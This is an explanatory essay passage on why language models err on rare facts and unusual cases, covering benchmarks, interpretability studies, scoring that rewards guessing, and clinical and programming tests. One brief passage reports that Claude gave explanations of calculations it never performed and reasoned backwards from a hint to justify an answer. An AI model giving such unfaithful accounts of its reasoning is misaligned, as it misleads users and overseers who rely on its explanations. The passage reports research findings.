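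Humanity's Last Exam is the best known of these tests and the least focused on recall. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions on mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. When it appeared in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. By September 2026, Fable 5.1 had scored 59.1% on the text-only questions in Artificial Analysis's version. In November, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The two scores come from different models and set-ups, so the difference between them does not measure how much the tools helped.

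HLE-Diamond, a later refinement of the exam, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it without tools (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Because half the questions test reasoning, a model could improve its score without learning any new facts.

### When the answer key is wrong

Obscure questions are hard to mark as well as to answer, because few people know the subject well enough to notice a mistake. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a lab that builds AI tools for science, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that published research directly contradicted the official answers to 29% of them, give or take about 4 points. The exam's makers later estimated expert disagreement at about 18% for questions in biology, chemistry and health.

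One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting about a millisecond, and it would probably be a solid. FutureHouse also noted that reviewers did not have to fully verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

Test makers add to the problem when they select hard questions by keeping only those a model is marked wrong on, because this raises the share with wrong official answers. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong official answer. A model answers 80% of the sound questions correctly and gives the true answer to the faulty ones, so it is marked wrong on 194 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones. If the test makers keep only those 224 questions, the faulty share rises from 3% to 13%. With a better model that answers 95% of the sound questions correctly,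 the share rises to 38%. As models improve, people therefore have to check the questions that models still fail more carefully.

Artificial Analysis corrected faulty questions when it removed the easy ones from AA-Omniscience. This may be why Fable 5.1 did slightly better on version 1.1 while most models did worse, since a model that knows the right answers gains most from corrections to the answer key. Some errors probably remain. If the key were still wrong on five of every 100 questions, and Fable 5.1 answered all five correctly, it would really have 73 right answers and 17 wrong ones. About 81% of its definite answers would then be right, instead of 76%.

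### From test questions to real ones

Discarding easy questions from a test also makes a model look less accurate than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose a model correctly answers 900 of the 1,000 factual questions that come up at a law firm in a month. If a test maker keeps the 100 questions it got wrong and only 50 of those it got right, the model scores 33% on the test. That score is useful for comparing models, but a firm relying on it would badly underestimate the model's accuracy on its own questions, which is 90%.

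People with unusual problems also filter their questions, because they ask mainly about things they could not answer themselves. But a question that is hard for a pharmacist is not always hard for a model. For example, several textbooks may describe a drug interaction that the pharmacist has never seen. The model's error rate in practice could fall anywhere between its rate on everyday questions and its rate on AA-Omniscience, and it will vary with the user.

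Advice also seldom depends on a single short fact. If a page of advice depends on ten facts as obscure as these, and the model's errors are independent, a 76% chance of getting each fact right gives about a 6% chance of getting all ten right. At 93% per fact, the chance is a little under 50%. These figures are pessimistic, because most real advice relies largely on more common facts, but they show how quickly small differences in reliability compound.

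The marking is also stricter in some ways than practical use requires. Under the grader's instructions, "1.5" is wrong when the official answer is version 1.5.0 of a programming library, a difference that would rarely trouble a programmer. In other ways the test is easier than practical use, because each question supplies the context, names the subject and specifies the form of the answer, so a model never has to decide which fact matters.

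## Why a model sounds sure when it lacks the knowledge

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The letters stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, and none of the chatbots said it didn't know. Telling a model to answer only if it knows the answer does not always help. An open model given this instruction still gave three different wrong dates when the researchers asked it three times for Kalai's birthday.

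Benchmarks count such errors without explaining them. Research since 2024 points to several causes, which can act together. Some leave signs that a user could notice, such as an answer that changes between attempts, but others can produce the same wrong answer almost every time.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs inside a model that it recognises a name. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into components, many of which match a recognisable concept. They asked Google's small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details about it right, and as unknown if it got every detail wrong.

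Some components were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One of the second kind responded to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", but not to the real film *12 Angry Men* or the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine".

These components also affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" component, the smaller model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also declined one about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" component lowered refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. The researchers had found both components in the pretrained model, yet the components influenced refusals in the chat version, so post-training had apparently linked an existing signal to refusal.

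Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of components that push the model to respond that it lacks information is active by default for any question, and a well-known name such as Michael Jordan suppresses it. Claude declines to name the sport that "Michael Batkin" plays because this unknown name doesn't suppress the group. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" components, Claude answered that Batkin plays chess.

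The same thing can happen without any interference if the model recognises a name but has learned little else about it. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. It responded that it could not confidently name a paper when asked about a less famous researcher.

Invented details are a particular problem in the long tail, because names usually appear in more documents than the details attached to them. A drug may appear in hundreds of lists of approved medicines while only one document gives its dose limit. A model that has learned the name but not the limit may therefore be more likely to invent a figure than one whose training data never mentioned the drug.

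Neither study shows how today's largest models handle such questions. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

Models differ in how much they use their internal signal that a name is unfamiliar. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) describes models, including Poland's Bielik, that wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes. The researchers could tell almost perfectly from the models' internal activity that the names were unfamiliar, but the models declined to answer only twice. Given the same prompts, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 declined in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes, 28 of 42 real but obscure athletes, and 7 of 42 well-known ones.

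A familiarity signal cannot distinguish an obscure person from an invented one. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) therefore warns that models which decline to answer when familiarity is low will decline more often on long-tail subjects. This prevents some fabricated answers, but it may also withhold the little a model does know about an obscure subject.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that predicts whether an answer will be right, which is closer to what a user needs. They found a component whose level typically differed before right and wrong answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would tell them apart about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same component responds to ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report of a fire whose cause is still under investigation. But when the researchers asked a model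 outright whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, so some information about its ignorance was available internally but hardly reached the reply.

### When a common fact displaces a rare one

A model can also answer wrongly when the question contains everything it needs. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. "North Korea" is so strongly associated with its leader that the word "singer" had too little effect. They call this overshadowing, and found that it occurs even when every statement in the training text is true.

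To measure it, they trained models on pairs of statements that share most of their words but have different endings, one common and one rare. Their measure is:

R = HR / RR

HR is how often the model gives the common ending to the rare prompt, and RR is how often it correctly gives the common ending to the common prompt. R is HR divided by RR. If a model wrongly gives the common ending to 38% of rare prompts and completes 95% of common ones correctly, R is 0.4.

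The researchers varied three quantities, one at a time:

- *P* is the number of common statements for each rare one, from 2 to 100.
- *L* is the length of the shared words plus the distinguishing words, divided by the length of the distinguishing words. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", one word distinguishes the question and six are shared, so *L* is 7.
- *S* is the size of the model.

In each case R rose in a straight line with the logarithm:

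R(P) = α log(P / P₀)

R(L) = β log(L / L₀)

R(S) = γ log(S / S₀)

The Greek letters set how steeply R rises, and P₀, L₀ and S₀ are the values at which each line reaches zero. Suppose R is 0.20 when the common statement is twice as frequent as the rare one, and 0.35 when it is ten times as frequent. The law then predicts 0.50 when it is 50 times as frequent, because each fivefold increase adds the same 0.15.

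The document counts described earlier therefore need to be compared with the counts for similar facts. A model may correctly recall a fact that appears in 100 documents if nothing resembles it, but may give a similar fact instead if that one appears in 10,000. For example, most text about a drug may give the standard dose. If a question asks about the dose for a patient on dialysis, only the word "dialysis" distinguishes it from the usual question. The longer and more standard the rest of the question is, the more easily that word can lose its influence on the answer.

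The claim that overshadowing grows with model size is harder to apply to current models. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models answered rare questions more accurately, so any increase in overshadowing on ordinary questions must be smaller than the gain in knowledge. Zhang and colleagues trained models on artificial data and tested models of up to 13 billion parameters. They attribute the effect to larger models compressing text more efficiently, which could merge a rare statement with the common one it resembles.

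Their remedy hides words in the prompt and checks how much the prediction changes. If hiding "singer" makes little difference, the word probably has too little influence on the answer, so the method increases it. This improved results on three tests by 13% to 28% without further training. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, an earlier paper by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), used the same kind of clue to predict errors before the model made them.

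A user can run a crude test by removing the unusual detail and asking again. If the model recommends the same dose whether or not the question mentions dialysis, either dialysis does not affect the dose or the model ignored it. The test does not show which is true, but the user then knows to check whether dialysis affects the dose.

### Facts that are stored but not retrieved

*Inside-Out* (2025), by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, tested whether models store more facts than they express. The researchers asked three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 facts such as who someone's spouse was or which company made a product. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and had another model grade them. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is correct.

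One study measured knowledge by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one and counting how often the correct answer received the higher score. One question asked Gemma 2 which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, though BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%. Two correct answers and four incorrect ones made eight pairs, and Gemma's probabilities ranked three of them correctly. A probe trained on Gemma's internal activations ranked all eight correctly.

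The probe measured 40% more knowledge, averaged over the three models, than the best method based on the models' output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is strong evidence of stored knowledge, although the probe only had to recognise the correct answer.

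The practical gain was much smaller. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have reached 32.0%.

Ordinary sampling settings can make the problem worse. Badhe and colleagues point out that many systems discard low-probability tokens before choosing the next one, and that the correct token for a rare fact is often among those discarded. Discarding these tokens keeps a chatbot from rambling, but it can also prevent it from giving an obscure correct answer.

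### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in much stronger models, testing 13 of them on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse (for example, "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" instead of "Where did Oasis play their first gig?").

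The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, they still failed to recall about a quarter to a third. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show where the difficulty lies:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Facts from the least-visited fifth of pages | Facts from the most-visited fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled directly, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
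| Recalled with reasoning, if stored | 83.4% | 95.9% |

A fact's popularity had little effect on whether the model had stored it, but a much larger effect on whether the model could retrieve it. Reasoning closed over 40% of the gap in recall. In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and at most 20% of the facts that were not stored. None of the questions required several steps, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored.

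The researchers acknowledge that other studies disagree about the effect of reasoning, and that some report more hallucinations with it. Their own results are compatible with this, because a model that has not stored a fact may reason its way to a plausible guess, and in their test such guesses were usually wrong. So more reasoning is most likely to help with a fact that the model has learned but cannot immediately produce.

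The 95% figure does not apply to the whole long tail. Calderon and colleagues describe even the facts on neglected Wikipedia pages as relatively prominent, and a dose limit found only in a single scanned manual is much rarer. The passages used to test storage, with a median length of 100 words, may also help a model infer the answer, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that it could guess.

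GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text, but 74% when the question reversed it. Reasoning reduced this gap from 9 percentage points to 2, and models did no worse when multiple-choice questions were reversed. The order matters for unusual problems. Medical references, for example, often start with a disease and list its symptoms, while a doctor starts with the symptoms. A model might therefore readily state that thallium causes hair loss, yet fail to suggest thallium when someone describes the hair loss. If so, it would help to ask for a list of candidate causes and then ask about each one by name.

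Developers can also train models to recall more of what they know. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can make it reliably recall facts it rarely produced before, without teaching it new ones. The method reinforces correct answers that the model already gives occasionally, so it would have nothing to reinforce for the facts that the models in *Inside-Out* failed to produce in 1,000 attempts.

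### Training on facts the model never learned

Some of a model's false confidence may come from fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) that introduces new facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied how many of the fine-tuning facts were new to a model. The model learned the new facts more slowly than facts consistent with its existing knowledge. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had previously learned.

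Training a model to state facts that are missing from its parameters plausibly also teaches it a habit of making statements it has no basis for. A hospital that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own list of obscure drugs could therefore make the chatbot's answers about ordinary drugs less reliable.

The lost facts may still be in the model. Gekhman and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuned models can retain internal traces of facts they no longer recall. Developers may also still be able to add rare knowledge through training. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* reports large gains from training on reworded text at a huge scale, which is very different from training on a few thousand question-and-answer pairs. A hospital can avoid the problem by letting its chatbot search the drug list.

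### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training teaches models to decline somewhat more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that it does not go further because most tests reward guessing. They prove that if a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a model maximises its expected score by never declining, since a wrong guess loses nothing.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right. Declining earns zero, and guessing earns:

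| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from guessing |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| 1 point | 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 |
| 3 points | 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 |

In general, with a penalty of *L* points, guessing pays only if the chance of being right is above:

t = L / (1 + L)

If a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, a model should guess only when its chance of being right is above 50% for a wrong-answer penalty of 1 point, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. A model with a 20% chance should guess only if the penalty is below a quarter of a point.

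Kalai and colleagues found that only one of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting ignorance. Even its grading scale can place an unhelpful "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini ranks first by accuracy alone, with 20.6% of questions answered correctly to GPT-5-mini's 16.0%, but it answered 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong.

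In a further experiment, they asked four leading models each SimpleQA question twice and had the same model compare its two answers. If the answers agreed, the system gave the first one, and otherwise it declined. The number of wrong answers follows from the published scores:

| Model | Right and wrong, answering normally | Right and wrong, with the check | Definite answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
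| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% and 28% | 61% and 9% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% and 44% | 42% and 14% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% and 47% | 36% and 15% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% and 30% | 34% and 20% | 55% → 63% |

The check made every model more trustworthy but less accurate. A developer judged by accuracy would have a reason to leave it out.

Kalai and colleagues propose giving the model an "open rubric" that states how the test scores wrong answers and refusals. The model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. When they told the models to always guess, and used the second answer only to help choose the better response, accuracy rose slightly for all four models. With an announced penalty of one point, GPT-5's average score was 0.18, compared with 0.05 when the same penalty was unannounced. Adding the check raised it to 0.30. Under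 an open rubric, the more careful system scored higher at every penalty they tested.

The proof about scoring is sound, but it does not show how much of the false confidence comes from scoring. That depends on what developers do with the scores, which the experiment did not examine. The instructions in AA-Omniscience also direct models to prefer admitting ignorance, but GPT-5 still usually guessed when it lacked the knowledge. An instruction helps only if a model has learned to act on it, as Gemini 4 Carbon apparently has.

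Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary tests are more realistic in one respect, because users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Users could add this to their prompts, but they would have to think of it. Better scoring also cannot correct a model that gives a wrong answer a high probability. Gemma gave "BMW" a 76% probability of being the maker of the Volvo B58, so a model that acted on that figure would still answer "BMW" under a penalty of three points for a wrong answer.

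### How wording and length affect the reader

Readers often make the problem worse by trusting a model's answers too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to its real accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

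A model can write orderly paragraphs about a little-known drug's dose limit as easily as about aspirin, because the style of such paragraphs is common in its training text even if the dose itself is rarely mentioned. Readers who don't know the subject can't check the answer against their own knowledge, so they may have little to judge it by except its tone and detail.

A model's explanation is also weak evidence of how it reached its answer. Anthropic found that when Claude was asked to calculate the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. A pharmacist who asks for the reasoning behind a dose can still check each step, but the fact that the model gave steps doesn't confirm that the dose is right.

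### Does stated confidence carry information on rare topics?

Models are poor at estimating, as a percentage, how likely their answers to difficult questions are to be right. In mid-2025, most models tested on Humanity's Last Exam had calibration errors above 70%, according to Kalai and colleagues. No model had a reported accuracy as high as 30%, so these errors must largely reflect overconfidence. The exam's questions are deliberately hard, so the figure exaggerates the problem for ordinary use. But Gekhman and colleagues also got poor results when they asked small models to rate answers to factual questions. They note that such ratings have mainly worked for reasoning tasks.

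The open-rubric experiment is a better test because the models had to act on their confidence. In almost every case, they declined more often as the required certainty rose, so their confidence was somewhat informative. But they were still too confident. When the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% certainty, all four models had negative average scores, which means fewer than 75% of their definite answers were right. At a threshold of 90%, fewer than 90% were right. A user who asks such a model to answer only when it is 90% sure will probably get fewer wrong answers, but should not expect nine out of ten answers to be correct.

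Agreement between repeated answers is often more useful for judging whether a model knows something than the confidence percentage it states. Someone who asks for an obscure birthday in three separate conversations and gets three different dates can tell that the model is guessing. On SimpleQA, asking each question a second time and discarding answers that didn't match removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, along with some right ones.

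Repeating a question is a less useful check when a common fact has displaced a rare one. If Gemma's answer about the B58 is BMW 76% of the time, two independent attempts will both give BMW about 58% of the time, and the agreement will reassure the user. Asking about "the Volvo B58 bus" might help more than repeating the question, because the extra word helps distinguish the bus from the engine.

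## Tests on unusual cases made of familiar parts

Most of the errors in the previous section involve facts that a model never learned or could not retrieve. The case of the pregnant dialysis patient with a blood clot is different because textbooks cover every part of it and only the combination is rare. Researchers test models on similar cases by combining common words, rules or symptoms in uncommon ways. Models did badly on these tests in 2023. The best models of 2025 matched doctors on one of them, but a familiar pattern can still lead a model to the wrong answer.

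### Rare words and unlikely answers

*In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) introduced LINT, a collection of 108,000 if-then statements generated from logical rules. The researchers sorted the statements into common and rare by the probability that a language model assigned to their wording. One common statement is that if a bag has trouble containing a clarinet, an upright piano cannot fit in it. A rare version replaces the clarinet with a pandeiro, a Brazilian tambourine, and the piano with a dhak, a large South Asian drum.

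They then took about 3,800 of the statements and asked models whether the conclusion followed. GPT-4 was right on 23.6% of the common statements and 18.7% of the rare ones, a relative drop of 21%. People were right on 83.1% of the common statements and 82.4% of the rare ones.

However, the people could use search engines, so an unfamiliar drum was only a small obstacle for them. GPT-4 also got credit for a statement only if it correctly answered 13 differently worded questions about it. If its errors on those questions were independent, its accuracy on each would have been about 90% for common statements and 88% for rare ones. Judging many of the rare statements also requires knowing an obscure word, so LINT tests rare facts as well as rare combinations.

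*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) largely avoided this problem by using tasks that follow a fixed rule and need almost no factual knowledge. One task was to decode a sentence by moving each letter back a set number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, but no easier to carry out. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded one sentence as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With the same sentence shifted by 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

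Arithmetic showed the same effect. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

| GPT-4's task | More familiar version | Less familiar version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | 51% (the answer is a likely sentence) | 13% (the answer is an unlikely one) |
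| Reverse the order of words | 97% (likely answer) | 53% (unlikely answer) |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (most common variant) | 23% (rare variant) |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | 21% (likely input) | 11% (unlikely input) |

McCoy and colleagues trace these errors to pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting likely text. This matters for unusual cases, where the usual advice is highly probable text but the right advice is often something people seldom write after a similar description.

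OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model trained to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the same tests, but that probability still affected its accuracy in the same ways.

### Clinical questions with a tempting wrong answer

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces M-ARC, a set of 100 multiple-choice medical questions on which habit leads to the wrong answer. The questions were designed to provoke the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method keeps someone from finding a better one.

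Some questions pair a familiar warning sign with a detail that rules out the usual explanation. Others give a measurement near or beyond a standard cutoff and a reason the cutoff does not apply to the patient. In 53% of the questions, one of the options is to gather more information. The questions require only basic medical knowledge, and Kim and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought it reasonable for a new medical graduate.

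The preprint by Kim and colleagues includes a question about a man who has spent his whole life on a space station and whose blood pressure is normally about 90/60. He appears to be sleeping, with a pressure of 75/59 and a pulse of 40. GPT-4o recommended norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, but the correct answer was to try to wake him.

Five physicians averaged 66% on the full test. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Several others scored near or below the 20% expected from guessing.

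The models were also overconfident. Kim and colleagues put each question to a model 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and treated agreement between the answers as the model's confidence. They scored this confidence with the Brier score, which is the average of:

(confidence − result)²

The score is the squared difference between the model's confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A model that gives the same wrong answer in 14 of 15 attempts has a confidence of 0.93 and scores 0.87 on that question. Even the best models often repeated the same wrong answer.

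Doctors also relied on habit. On 20 of the questions, at least three of the five physicians chose a wrong answer. Of these 20, DeepSeek-R1 answered nine correctly in at least 11 of 15 attempts and eight incorrectly in at least 11 of 15. Kim and colleagues take this consistency as evidence that the questions were not ambiguous and the answer key was not faulty, but a question that most doctors miss may still have a debatable answer. They also acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet such patients.

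The same research group repeated the test with newer models in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026). Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast also showed no significant difference from the physicians. On the 20 questions that most physicians missed, Claude was consistently right on 11 and consistently wrong on five. Newer models were also better calibrated, so agreement between attempts was a better sign that an answer was right.

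This is a large improvement in about a year, although the comparison with doctors is rough because it includes only five physicians. The true average for physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 75%. Kim and colleagues had put the questions online, so some of the newer models may have trained on them. The models in the retest are now more than a year behind the best available, and current ones probably do better.

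*MedEinst*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, uses a larger set of 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has an ordinary case and a near-copy in which altered evidence changes the diagnosis. The main measure is the share of altered cases that a model misdiagnoses, counting only pairs where it diagnosed the ordinary case correctly. For example, if a model diagnosed 900 ordinary cases correctly but misdiagnosed 360 of their altered versions, the rate would be 40%.

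Chen and colleagues report that leading models diagnosed the ordinary cases accurately but had severe problems with the altered ones. The pairs are helpful because a correct diagnosis in the ordinary case shows that the model has knowledge of that disease. But it may have less knowledge of the disease in the altered case, so some errors could come from that gap rather than from habit.

### When the usual answer does harm

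An example from hospital pharmacy shows how a habitual answer can be dangerous. A man takes phenytoin for epilepsy and still has occasional seizures. A blood test shows 8 milligrams of phenytoin per litre, below the usual target range of 10 to 20. For most patients, raising the dose would be reasonable.

This man, however, also has kidney failure, and his blood contains only 2.0 grams of albumin per decilitre, about half the normal amount. Albumin is a protein that normally binds about 90% of the phenytoin in the blood. The test measures all the phenytoin, but only the unbound part affects the brain. Low albumin increases the unbound share, and kidney failure increases it further by weakening the binding. Pharmacists have a formula for patients with severe kidney failure that estimates what the test would have shown if binding were normal:

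corrected level = measured level / (0.1 × albumin + 0.1)

For this patient:

8 / (0.1 × 2.0 + 0.1) = 8 / 0.3 = 26.7 milligrams per litre

The man's phenytoin level looked too low but is probably too high. A higher dose could leave him confused and unsteady on his feet. Even a small increase can raise the level sharply, because the liver can clear only a limited amount of the drug at a time.

Now suppose he also takes valproate, another epilepsy drug, which pushes phenytoin off albumin. The formula does not account for this, so 26.7 may be too low. A model that has learned how the binding works can still infer the direction of the error and recommend measuring the unbound phenytoin before anyone raises the dose.

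Advice to raise the dose usually follows a low phenytoin level, so a model could repeat that advice and overlook the patient's albumin and kidney failure. It might explain protein binding correctly when asked about it, yet fail to consider it when asked about the dose. It may therefore help to ask the model first how each unusual feature of the patient changes the meaning of the test, and then what to do.

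### Programming languages that almost nobody uses

Programming offers a cleaner test because a computer can check every answer. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) contains 80 programming problems in five obscure languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single symbol, for operations such as moving along a row of memory cells and changing their contents. Whitespace programs use only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play.

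The benchmark covers five leading models and five ways of prompting them. The best result in any language was 11.2%, from GPT-5.4 in a two-dimensional language called Befunge-98. Accuracy on the same problems in Python was 100%. The models clearly knew how to solve the problems but usually could not write the solutions in an unfamiliar language. Part of the gap, though, comes from the languages themselves, which would be awkward even for a programmer who knew them well. Brainfuck, for example, has no named variables or functions.

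A later study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), used four of the languages to test coding agents, which can write and run code over many steps. The agents adapted through metaprogramming, or writing programs that produce other programs. For example, an agent might write a Python program that outputs the required Brainfuck code. It can then work out most of the solution in Python, which it has had far more training on.

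This suggests that a model's low score without tools can underestimate what it could do with them. But an agent can run a faulty program and see it fail within seconds, while a pharmacist who follows bad advice about phenytoin may not learn of the mistake until the patient is ill.

### Learning methods instead of answers

Broad text can help a model with a case that nobody has described only if the model learns something from other cases that carries over. Ruis and colleagues provide evidence that models do this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document raised or lowered the probability of a particular answer. They studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and 2.5 billion tokens of their pretraining text.

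For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions mostly depended on different documents. For simple mathematical problems, many of the influential documents showed how to solve that type of problem, using formulas or code, and a document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same type. The influential documents for these problems usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results.

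A web page might show that the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8) has a slope of (8 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 3. A model that learns the method from such pages can find the slope of a line through points that appear in no document.

This kind of learning matters because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of documents. Suppose a field has 1,000 principles, such as "low albumin increases the unbound share of phenytoin", and each appears in many documents. They form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. No literature could describe all these combinations, but a model that can apply each principle may not need a description of every combination.

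The study does not show that models can do this across medicine or law. School mathematics is too common to count as a rare skill, although the larger OLMo models did learn an artificial rule from relatively few examples. Influence functions give only estimates, and 2.5 billion tokens are a small part of a model's training text, so the rest could have contained the answers. The clinical tests add a further difficulty, because even a model that has learned the right method must recognise when a case calls for it.

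### Getting it right every time

A model may also apply a method correctly in one case and fail in a nearly identical one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

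Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and with several tries allowed, they succeeded on every group of questions at least once. But when the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%. At the other extreme, one model's consistent score was 80 points below its score with several tries allowed.

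Occasional errors are enough to produce a gap like that of the top five models. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, and its errors are independent, it will answer four in a row correctly only 89% of the time. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that these models lack some basic ability, but it does mean that one good answer about an unusual case is limited evidence that a model will answer the next, slightly different case correctly.

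As with AA-Omniscience, the choice of questions makes models look worse than they would in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong in four tries. They also looked for questions where a failure would seem absurd.

Errors on the exam show where a model may misread an unusual case, though the exam does not specifically test rare combinations. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. If a pharmacist photographs the phenytoin patient's chart, a model could misread the albumin figure and then reason correctly from the wrong number, an error the pharmacist could avoid by typing in the figures.

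## Clinical studies of rare disease

Rare diseases offer a fairly direct test of whether models have learned anything useful from the long tail of human writing. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, over 7,000 diseases each affect fewer than one person in 2,000, and patients wait four to eight years on average for a diagnosis. No doctor can know all of these diseases. About 70 to 80% have a genetic cause, so a laboratory can often confirm or rule out a model's suggestion.

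The results so far are very uneven. In one study, a model helped specialists diagnose 18 patients who were still undiagnosed after earlier reviews. In another, open models given findings from ordinary hospital records missed most of the rare diseases, even with ten guesses per patient. Most of these studies use real patients' cases, whereas researchers wrote the clinical questions in the previous section so that answering from habit would fail.

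### Reanalysing 376 unsolved cases

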